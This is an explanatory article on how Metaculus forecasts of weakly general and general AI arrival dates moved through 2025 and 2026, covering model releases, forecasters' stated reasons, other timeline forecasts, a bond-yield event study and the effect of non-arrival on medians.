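The weakly general AI median moved about 13 months later over 2025, in three stages. It was 14 October 2026 in a copy from no later than 2 March, and had moved almost four months later by 30 June. Anthropic released Claude 4 between these two readings, on 22 May, but there is no reading from April or May to show how the median moved around that date.

The median then moved another 12 weeks later in 18 days, to 2 May 2027. During that time, xAI released its Grok 4 model and 18 people joined the question. If nobody else had updated, the newcomers would have held about a fifth of the weight under Metaculus's present weighting formula. They could have caused the whole change by giving roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI arriving before May 2027.

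OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many people found it disappointing. But the median date for weakly general AI was 13 days earlier on 31 August than on 18 July, and another three days earlier on 5 September. If the index dates are right, the median did not move later in the first four weeks after the release. The probability of a date after 2200 rose from 1.5% to 2.3%, a small sign of growing doubt.

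The median moved most between 5 September and 30 October, from April 2027 to October 2027. Wiblin remembers October as the low point for opinion about AI. That month the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, as "slop" that would take another decade to fix. GPT-5 may have contributed to this mood, but the delay between its release and the change in the median makes it hard to attribute the change to GPT-5.

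The general AI question has no dated reading between February and October 2025, so its move to later dates could have happened in any of those months. In the second half of October, its median moved earlier, from October 2033 to June 2033, while the weakly general question moved later. Wiblin says the general AI median moved two and a half years later over the year, from July 2031 to November 2033. His comparison leaves out the fall to April 2030 early in the year, so it understates how far the median then moved toward later dates.

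Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. Neither median seems to have moved earlier at first. By late January the general AI median was about five months later than on 30 October. The weakly general median was also later at its next reading, in March.

### The reasons people gave

Metaculus lets users post "key factors" on a question and vote on them, but these are a poor guide to why forecasters chose their dates. On 30 October 2025, the weakly general question's page listed a war between China and Taiwan first, with 27 votes. An AI becoming a student at a Viennese arts university, apparently a joke, had 22 votes. People who wrote about their own forecasts gave better explanations.

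Wiblin attributes much of the change to disappointment with reasoning models, whose gains in mathematics and programming carried over to practical work much less than developers had hoped. One senior employee at an AI company told him that this had removed a plausible route to very rapid progress.

Another concern was how much computing power further improvement would take. Wiblin reported that more than two thirds of the gains from reasoning models had come from letting them think for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older training method of predicting text. There were too few chips to keep increasing thinking time or reinforcement learning at the same rate. Wiblin was not very confident in this argument, because companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an older method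 stopped producing gains.

Other, older doubts also received more attention that year. Models did well in demonstrations but changed most workplaces little. They also lacked what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as new employees do. Faster programming might not speed up AI research much if other parts of the work remained slow.

By July 2026, Wiblin had largely withdrawn the argument about cost, which had been one of the main reasons for later dates six months earlier. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that AI completed the tasks in METR's tests for around 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks grew longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people gave them bigger jobs.

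### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research quantified how he had changed his forecast of when AI could carry out all AI research and development without people. This milestone has no robotics test, so his dates are not directly comparable with those on the general AI question.

His main evidence was METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR expresses the length as the time a skilled person would need. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. Developers would greatly scale up reinforcement learning and get much larger training runs to work. By August, that could have produced:

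- a time horizon of eight hours;
- near-maximum scores on SWE-bench Verified without extra thinking time;
- a score of perhaps 75 to 80% on Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions.

Developers did scale up reinforcement learning, and several trained models with far more computing power than GPT-4 had used, but no very large jump followed. METR measured a time horizon of a little over two hours for GPT-5. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but slower than Greenblatt had thought likely. The data also fitted a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

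He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. If that pace continued, models would need four years, or about eight and a half doublings, to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially at that point. Models would have to double their time horizon every 96 days to reach that point by the start of 2028, and he gave this about a 25% chance.

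Even if that happened, he thought it would probably take substantially more than a year to get from month-long tasks to automating all the engineering in AI research. Automating the rest of the research might take another three months to a year and a half. He now thought most routes to full automation before 2028 would require a breakthrough.

He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. The second drop was smaller partly because some evidence from 2025 favored earlier dates. Progress had matched or exceeded the trend, which made it less likely that AI would stall soon after GPT-4 and strengthened the case for extending the trend into the 2030s. He judged that this evidence did not outweigh the lack of unusually fast progress.

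One commenter asked whether he was reading too much into a single release. OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors and attracted users, in which case GPT-5 would be weak evidence of what the company could build. This objection applies less to his figures for the whole year, which included models from several companies. Another commenter argued that METR's tasks and SWE-bench covered only a small part of real software engineering. If so, even a correct extrapolation of time horizons could give the wrong date for automated research.

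Progress over the following year was faster than he expected. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's level would have brought the time horizon to about nine hours by July 2026. By then, Wiblin reported a doubling time of four months and models that often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours.

### Was 2025 a slow year?

Progress in 2025 was close to what the 421 people surveyed by Binksmith and colleagues had predicted at the start of the year. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts with the results.

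| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking-competition problems | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

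Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so as a group they expected AI to advance quickly. AI still matched or beat their median forecast on every measure except software repairs. That same year, the Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI dates later.

Progress did fall short of forecasts that were faster still, such as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

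The survey also helps explain how someone could accept the benchmark results and still choose a later date. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. Some of the disagreement about AGI is over how much benchmarks reveal, not how fast scores will rise. Even if every score matched expectations, a forecaster could have trusted benchmarks less by autumn 2025 than in January.

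The revenue figure is evidence against that kind of doubt, because customers paid almost twice as much as the respondents had expected. The survey gave them an outdated baseline, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a current one, the growth rates many of them assumed would have produced a forecast of at most about $19 billion.

### Agents, proofs and the medians of 2026

Opinion among programmers changed in December 2025. Many who used Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, found they could leave it to work on large projects by itself. Karpathy, who had called agents slop two months earlier, wrote that they were transforming the profession. Wiblin knew of no new solution to continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. As models improved, they had become less likely to fail at any one step of a long task.

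If the excitement over agents moved the general AI median, it did so slowly. The median was still November 2033 in Wiblin's January recording, but it moved to April 2033 by 26 February and August 2032 by 20 March. The date therefore moved about 15 months earlier within three months of the excitement. The weakly general median was five months later in March than in November, so forecasters did not treat agents as a reason to expect both dates sooner. Long programming projects are closer to the general question's APPS test than to the weakly general question's *Montezuma's Revenge* test.

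Much of the change on the general question did not last. By 20 June its median was back at February 2033, and the weakly general median had moved to 23 June 2028, the latest reading in this period. Between 30 October 2025 and 20 June 2026, the general question's late quartile moved earlier, from June 2045 to June 2041, while its early quartile moved later, from October 2028 to March 2029. Forecasters now thought both a very long wait and AGI within the next two or three years were less likely.

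In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The disproof had no visible effect on the two Metaculus medians, which were both later in June than in March. Neither question tests research mathematics, so the result had little direct bearing on their criteria. Wiblin did not change his own timeline either, because he already expected AI to be good at mathematics and the model had found its answer by methodically trying possible approaches. He said he would have been more impressed by a sudden insight, which developers do not train for directly.

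The large fall in the medians came after 20 June. In the next copy, the general AI median had moved 27 months earlier, to 8 November 2030, and the weakly general median had moved almost ten months earlier, to 3 September 2027. The general question's late quartile had moved from June 2041 to October 2036.

The search index gives both 26 July and 26 October for this copy, so it is hard to say what forecasters were responding to. The comment counts favour October. The weakly general question gained 25 comments in the three months before 20 June and another 65 between then and this copy, which is plausible for four months but very high for five weeks. However, the question's early quartile is 23 September 2026, so if the copy dates from October, forecasters were giving more than a 25% chance that a system had already met the criteria. That is possible, because a later ruling can still set an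 earlier date.

If October is correct, the interval includes some of the year's most important mathematical results. In September OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million award, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. If July is correct, the drop came before all of these results. Even if October is correct, forecasters had four months of other news to consider, including new models and further revenue growth, so it is unknown how much of the drop was due to mathematics.

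A copy of the page made between 10 November and 6 December shows that the general AI median had since moved nearly seven months earlier, to 15 April 2030. Metaculus lists a 10 November post by the AI Futures Project there among the factors affecting the forecast. The post discusses a report in which METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. The timing is consistent with forecasters responding to that report, but other news could also have contributed.

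The forecasts still contradicted each other, though less than when Christopher King noticed the problem in 2023. In the October or July copy, Metaculus gives a median wait of 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding this to the weak AGI date of September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for general AI. The same calculation from the copy of 30 October 2025 puts superintelligence nearly three years before general AI.

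### Neither question has resolved

The general AI question was still open in the copy from late 2026. The weakly general question was open in its latest copy, from October or July, and nobody appears to have reported a resolution since.

Metaculus has some discretion in resolving the general question. In the version of the criteria that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, one successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test if the site's administrators consider the test well designed. A robot may assemble an equivalent of the specified model car, and a "sufficiently similar" demonstration counts, though people could disagree about whether a demonstration is similar enough.

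No one seems to have formally disputed whether a particular system had met either set of criteria. The public objections concern what the questions measure. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model might pass all the general AI tests without being able to develop new abilities. Traders gave a 76% chance that the creator would not consider the system that passed to be AGI. Very few people seem to have traded in the market. Its page cites a forecast range of 2026 to 2047, so the 76% figure probably dates from before 2025.

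### Other forecasters and their definitions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, but it shifted back toward earlier dates before the lasting fall on Metaculus. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid AI self-improvement was 2028 in April 2025, and other members' medians ranged into the early 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

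In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. A major reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before programming was fully automated. This was a correction to the model, and it did not depend on new systems performing worse than expected.

By April the group's forecasts had started to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the growing use of programming agents. Claude Opus 4.6 also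 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

The larger change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AI, even if it could hire the best in the world. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

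METR's report was their biggest single reason. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these extrapolations rely on information about Anthropic, some of it reported by its own staff, so they are not independent confirmation.

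Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were changing their forecasts too much, too quickly. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought people should have made many of these updates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly they were progressing. Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews in 2025 had popularised several arguments for later dates, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

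The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, known as LEAP, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, according to the Korean-language article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outdo the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. In June, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI, which includes a robotics test, in 2033, 17 years earlier than the panel. The panel's date should be earlier because its definition has no physical test, but later because the definition is so broad.

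Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October. The report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would prove the prediction right or wrong.

The panel has often been too cautious about shorter-term progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including his own as a panel member. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel, expecting a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Most of the panel expected AI to complete three-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

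By Todd's assessment, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since advances they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. AI researchers badly misjudged mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI announced such a solution in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

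Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had a stake in the outcome, though he also scored his own mistakes. His results are a good reason to doubt forecasts of slow growth in benchmark scores and revenue. They are weaker evidence against the panel's 2050 date, which depends on how soon those gains extend to almost all intellectual work at an affordable cost. Todd and most other forecasters had correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

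## What the forecasts did around thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus's own history of the general AI question, which doesn't have the gaps that saved copies do. They could therefore measure the median at the same interval before and after every release. The July 2026 version of their paper is mainly about the bond market, and they used the forecasts to sort releases into good and bad news about the speed of AI progress.

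The median forecast moved earlier at 17 of the 30 release dates and later at the other 13. This is close to the even split expected by chance, so the count alone does not show that releases move the forecast earlier.

### How they measured the changes

The 30 dates run from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They cover releases by four companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models were most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between pairs of answers. Andrews and Farboodi included the major updates to each company's main series of models. The list has 31 models and 30 dates because GPT-4 and the first Claude were released on the same day.

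The event window covers 15 trading days on each side of the release, or about six weeks. For ChatGPT, it runs from about 8 November to 21 December 2022. A shorter window could miss forecasters who take weeks to update, and a longer one would include more unrelated news.

Andrews and Farboodi call a release "faster" if the median moved earlier over the window and "slower" if it moved later. The table's last column gives the probability of getting at least the observed number of faster releases if both directions were equally likely.

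| Period | Release dates | Median moved earlier | Median moved later | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to December 2023 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 23% |
| 2024 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 77% |
| 2025 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 40% |
| Whole period | 30 | 17 | 13 | 29% |

They give these totals but no list of directions for individual releases, so the split can't settle how forecasters responded to GPT-4 or GPT-5.

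The median always changed, but this means little. Metaculus calculates it at least to the day, and in six weeks some people will almost always add or update forecasts. A one-day move also counts as much as a one-year move.

### Is 17 out of 30 more than chance?

If releases had no effect and the median was equally likely to move either way, 17 or more of the 30 moves would be to earlier dates about 29% of the time. The count would have to reach 20 for that probability to fall just below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

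The count does not rule out an effect from releases either. It is compatible with a true rate of earlier moves anywhere between about 39% and 73%. Even if releases moved the date earlier two thirds of the time, a sample of 30 would contain 20 or more such moves only a little over half the time.

This calculation also treats the 30 windows as separate observations, but many of them overlap. The windows for Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, which came out a day apart, share 29 of 30 daily changes. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 came out within a week in November 2025, so one fall in the median that month could have counted as three moves to an earlier date. A set of windows with no overlap can include only about 13 of the 30, and even a strong tendency would be hard to detect with so few observations.

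The assumption that both directions are equally likely is doubtful too. Since the median tends to drift later when there is no news, 17 moves to earlier dates are slightly less likely to happen by chance than 17 heads in 30 coin tosses. But the median fell so far in the winter of 2022 to 2023 that most six-week windows from those months would probably show a move to an earlier date, with or without a release.

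Counting how often the median moved earlier or later can be misleading. In 2025 it moved earlier around nine of the 16 release dates, but by Wiblin's figures it ended the year more than two years later than it began. From early January, the 16 windows cover every trading day of the year except about a week around the start of September, so most of the move to later dates must have happened inside them. Either the changes around the other seven releases were larger, or several overlapping windows included the same brief move earlier.

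Changes in the median also roughly cancelled out over the three years that contain 27 of the 30 release dates. The median had already fallen to about 2033 by 24 March 2023, and it was 2033 again in February 2026, according to the forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. The other three release dates came before this period.

### The weakly general AI question

In an earlier version of their paper, from September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi measured how forecasts on both AGI questions changed around 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including models from DeepSeek. They also calculated the same changes around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates, a comparison that the simple count lacks.

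On the weakly general AI question, the typical change around a release was toward an earlier date. This change was larger than random dates would usually produce for the median and the early quartile, and borderline for the late quartile. On the general AI question, there was no clear change. If anything, the forecast moved later.

They suggest that forecasters saw the new models as progress toward a weakly general system but thought general AI would need more fundamental advances. The robotics requirement fits this explanation.

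The result for the weakly general question could be consistent with the saved copies, in which its median moved about 11 months later between spring 2023 and the end of 2024. The windows in this version were shorter, 15 calendar days on each side of a release, and covered only about half of that period. If releases were usually encouraging, the median could have moved earlier around them and then later by a larger amount in the quiet weeks between them.

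The early quartile had moved well before the release dates. At least part of the change therefore came before the public could use the models, which makes it harder to attribute the change to the releases themselves. Some forecasters may have had early access or heard rumours, or they may have been responding to something else.

Andrews said more broadly in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that releases "give people hope that artificial general intelligence is coming closer". In the paper, this was true only of the weakly general question, but a reader of the article could easily think it applied to the harder one.

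The September version's medians for the end of 2024 also differ from other records, which casts doubt on the data. The September version gives August 2033 for general AI and March 2027 for weakly general AI. Wiblin gives a general AI median of July 2031 for almost the same time, and saved copies of the weakly general question show late 2026.

Reading the median a few days apart would not produce a two-year gap unless the median moved very suddenly. Andrews and Farboodi describe their data as a weighted combination of individual forecasts, and their weights may differ from those used for the median on the question page. If so, some of the 30 changes could have gone in the opposite direction on the page that forecasters and journalists saw. Anyone repeating the study should first check which version of the community prediction the data contain.

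### Were the slower releases bad news?

Forecasters could give a later date on the general AI question without being disappointed with AI as a whole. Andrews and Farboodi checked this using the parity question (whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040) over the same 30 windows.

| Change in the parity question's probability | 17 faster releases | 13 slower releases |
|---|---|---|
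| Rose | 7 | 3 |
| Fell | 1 | 1 |
| Stayed the same | 9 | 9 |
| Average change | Up 1.3 percentage points | Up 0.5 percentage points |

The probability that machines would reach parity by 2040 rose on average in both groups. Around the slower releases, it rose slightly, even though forecasters moved their date for general AI later. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that these releases were still good news on average, but less good than the others.

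The evidence for this is thin. The probability had almost no room left to rise after autumn 2023, so nearly all of the average change comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. Only seven of the 30 dates fall in that period, and just two of those were slower releases, so the average for the slower group could depend largely on one or two windows.

The two questions also measure different things. A forecaster who first thought AGI might come in either 2027 or 2050, then settled on 2035, could move their median later and still raise their probability for 2040. The parity figures suggest that a later median does not always mean less confidence in AI, but they are too limited to show how often it has some other cause.

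### Bond yields as an outside check

The forecast changes could be mostly noise, caused by a few newcomers or by people who happened to update that month. One way to test this is to see whether something outside Metaculus moved with them. Andrews and Farboodi used the yields on US government bonds, the annual return an investor gets by buying a bond at today's price and holding it until the government repays it. When investors want more bonds, prices rise and yields fall. (The MIT Sloan article describes bond prices as falling after releases, but lower yields mean that they rose.)

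Expectations about AI could affect yields by changing how much people want to save. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make everyone far richer or to end humanity. In both cases, investors should demand higher yields to lend.

Yields fell around the 30 release dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some bond maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 faster releases. If the forecast changes were pure noise, sorting the releases by them would be random, and yields should have moved similarly in both groups.

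To judge how likely the pattern was to arise by chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random trading days. Each set had the same number of faster and slower dates in each year as the real list. They then adjusted for having tested many bonds. The probability of falls as extreme as those around the faster releases was 0.7% for a window of 15 trading days on each side and 4% for a window of 30 days on each side. Yields around the slower releases were well within the normal range.

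The second group is smaller and its results are noisier, so a clear fall in only the first group does not prove that the groups differ. A rank correlation is a more direct test. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the 30 releases by how far the median moved, then by how far yields moved, and compared the two orders. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| US Treasury bond | Rank correlation, 15 trading days on each side | Rank correlation, 30 trading days on each side |
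|---|---|---|
| 1-year | 0.20 | -0.08 |
| 5-year | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 10-year | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 15-year | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 20-year | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 30-year | 0.43 | 0.18 |

In the short window, yields tended to fall more the further the median forecast moved toward an earlier date. For bonds of 10 to 20 years, correlations this strong would arise by chance about 1% of the time or less. The relationship was weakest for one-year bonds, as one would expect if investors were revising their views about the distant future. In the longer window, none of the correlations was statistically significant. Other news may have obscured the relationship, or it may never have been very robust.

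Overlapping windows are a problem for this test too. Two releases a day apart have almost the same forecast change and yield change. If the forecast and the yield both happened to fall that month, the test counts the coincidence twice. The test also assumes that every order of the 30 releases is equally likely, which is not true when neighbouring releases have to rank close together. The reported 1% therefore overstates the strength of the evidence.

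Andrews and Farboodi also tried a method that allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the bond data forward and backward in time. The falls around the faster releases remained significant in the short window (p = 0.03) but not in the long one (p = 0.12). The method needs a long run of data after each release, so they left out everything after 7 July 2025.

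Unrelated events could have produced some of the pattern. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4, and bond investors had far more reason to react to the collapse. The results were similar when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one date. When they dropped two or three, yields still fell around the faster releases, but for some combinations the falls were no longer statistically significant. The falls also remained after they adjusted for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news, at least for longer bonds.

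The direction of the falls remains a puzzle, since the simplest theory predicts that faster progress should raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations:

- Investors may expect slower growth in consumption, or may see less chance of an extreme outcome.
- AI may make wealthy people richer, and they save a larger share of their money.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

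Their data can't show which is right. The Metaculus check doesn't depend on the answer, but the falls would be less likely to be a coincidence if a theory had predicted them in advance.

The evidence from share prices is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia shares behaved unusually at most briefly around either group of releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* used shorter windows and compared companies whose shares tend to move with AI news with companies whose shares do not. The AI-sensitive companies did better by about 1.1% over the three days around 29 releases from leading developers, and by about 0.3% around 36 releases from other developers. Investors seem to have learned something from the major releases within days. The comparison did not use forecasts, so it is not evidence that the releases that impressed investors also moved the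 Metaculus median.

### Open and closed models

Björkegren repeated the exercise in January 2026 with a broader list of 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025. Of these, 24 were closed and 23 had open weights. The open models came mainly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and Google. All the models on Andrews and Farboodi's main list are closed.

Björkegren used the same question and windows. The forecast moved in similar ways around open and closed releases. This is somewhat surprising, because open models tended to be further behind the best available system, so forecasters should have learned less from them about the limits of AI. Forecasters may have cared about how quickly the technology was spreading, or the changes may have had little to do with the particular model in the window.

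The timing of the releases supports the second explanation. From February 2024 to August 2025, almost every trading day was within 15 trading days of some release on Björkegren's list, apart from about four weeks in the autumn of 2024. The window around a closed model's release often contained open releases, and vice versa, so the changes around open models would have looked partly similar even if forecasters had responded only to closed ones.

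Bond yields, in contrast, moved in opposite directions after closed and open releases. After allowing for the general trend, the yield on 30-year bonds was about 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after a closed release than 15 trading days before it, and about 0.13 points higher after an open release. When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The forecasts moved the same way around both kinds of release, so yields should have too if they depended mainly on when investors expected AGI. Investors seem to have been responding to something else, perhaps who would profit from the technology or how much companies would need to borrow. If so, bond yields are a poor measure of beliefs about AGI dates, and their agreement with Metaculus in one sample is less reassuring.

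Björkegren also split the releases by whether the forecast date had moved earlier or later, as Andrews and Farboodi had done, and found no consistent difference in yields. Among closed models alone, yields fell somewhat more around releases that brought the forecast date forward, which matches the pattern Andrews and Farboodi found, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around releases that brought the date forward, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

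The samples also differ in how they date some releases. Andrews and Farboodi date Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024, while Björkegren uses 28 March, about seven weeks earlier. For OpenAI's first reasoning model, Andrews and Farboodi use the preview on 12 September 2024, and Björkegren uses the full release on 5 December. The predicted AGI date could easily have moved earlier in the window around one release date and later in the window around the other.

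### The missing o3 announcement

Neither study includes OpenAI's announcement of o3 on 20 December 2024, because both use release dates. Forecasters probably learned more from that announcement than from many of the listed releases.

The announcement falls outside every window on Andrews and Farboodi's main list. The window around o1-preview closed in early October 2024, and the next one, around Gemini 2.0 Flash, opened in about the second week of January, so any change in the forecast during the first two weeks after the announcement doesn't affect the 17-to-13 split.

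In Björkegren's data, the same date falls within the windows for o1, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek V3. If forecasters responded to o3 before the end of December, the method would attribute that response to all four models and not to o3.

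## Why the medians stayed flat or moved later

The median dates stayed flat or moved later for long stretches after 2020, even as AI systems kept improving. Four things can cause this: another year passing without AGI, progress that forecasters had already expected, progress on tests that were never the main obstacle, and turnover among the forecasters. The first is the easiest to check, because anyone can calculate its effect from a published forecast.

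### Non-arrival

Each day without a qualifying system rules out one possible arrival date. Let F(s) be the probability that an old forecast gave to arrival by date s. If nothing has happened by date t, a forecaster with no other news should drop the probability before t and scale up the rest until it adds up to 100% again. The probability of arrival by a later date s then becomes

(F(s) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

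The new median, m, is the date at which this equals one half, which gives

F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2.

For example, if 25% of the old probability has lapsed, the new median is the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%.

The effect is large on the weakly general AI question because its forecasters gave so much probability to the near future. In the copy that a search index dates to 30 December 2024, the median was 14 October 2026 and the quartiles were 1 September 2025 and 8 May 2029. Non-arrival by 1 September 2025 removes the first 25% of the probability, so the new median is the date by which the old forecast reached 62.5%. If probability is spread evenly between the old median and the upper quartile, that date is in late January 2028. The median therefore moves 15 months later after about eight months of waiting, without any bad news about AI.

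Metaculus doesn't publish this calculation. The estimates in the third column are original and rest on the December quartiles alone.

| Date without arrival | Probability ruled out | Median from non-arrival alone | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 25% | Late January 2028 | 19 April 2027 (on 31 August) |
| 30 October 2025 | 29% | Early April 2028 | 17 October 2027 |
| 20 March 2026 | 37% | September 2028 | 11 April 2028 |
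| 20 June 2026 | 43% | Late December 2028 | 23 June 2028 |

The median forecast of April 2028 is 18 months later than the one recorded in December 2024, but by one measure forecasters had become slightly more optimistic. If they had only removed the dates that had passed without AGI from the December 2024 forecast, its median would have moved even later, to September 2028. That adjusted forecast gave a 43% chance of arrival by 11 April 2028, whereas forecasters now gave 50%.

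Autumn 2025 is an exception. The median moved six months later between 5 September and 30 October, and the fact that AGI had not arrived in that time accounts for only about two of those months. The rest fits the gloomy mood Wiblin remembers from October.

Straight lines probably overstate the effect, because probability usually decreases toward later dates. A curve that falls more smoothly between the quartiles gives early November 2027 instead of late January 2028 for the first row, and early August 2028 instead of September for the third. Both of the curve's dates are still later than the actual medians.

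Non-arrival explains less of the change on the general AI question. In February 2025 its median was April 2030 and its early quartile was 10 October 2026. If forecasters had spread the 25% probability before that quartile evenly over the months, a little under 10% would have been on dates that had passed by 11 October 2025. Ruling out those dates would move the median to late October 2031, but the actual median was October 2033, so non-arrival accounts for about 19 of the 42 months of change. It would account for all 42 only if forecasters had put about 22% on dates before October 2025 and only 3% on the following year.

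The general AI median moved by only three months between spring 2023 and the start of 2025, even though 21 months of possible arrival dates passed. Ruling out those dates shifts the median later, but the size of the shift is unknown because nobody appears to have published the quartiles from spring 2023. Something must have offset it, possibly mildly good news about AI.

Another reason is that some forecasters neglect to update their forecasts. They should apply the formula themselves, because the platform doesn't do it for them. A forecast made in 2022 keeps giving probability to dates that have since passed until the forecaster changes it. The copy with the December quartiles still gave a 0.2% chance that AGI would arrive before 27 March 2020, almost five years earlier. The input tool may add to the problem. According to Metaculus, forecasters build their forecasts from up to five logistic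 curves, which are smooth and bell-shaped, so they can't easily cut one off at today's date.

### Why a median can drift predictably

Forecasters should expect their probability for a fixed date to stay the same on average, which is a stricter rule than applies to a median. The December forecast gave a 50% chance of arrival by 14 October 2026 and a 25% chance of arrival by 1 September 2025. If a system arrived by the earlier date, the first probability would rise to 100%. Otherwise, it would fall to one third. The weighted average is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33.3%, or 50%, the same as the original forecast. Forecasters who expect a different average already have a reason to change their forecast.

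The median does not balance out in this way. In three cases out of four it moves 15 months later, and in the fourth the event happens and no date is left to forecast. Forecasters who have made no mistake can therefore know in advance that their median will probably move later.

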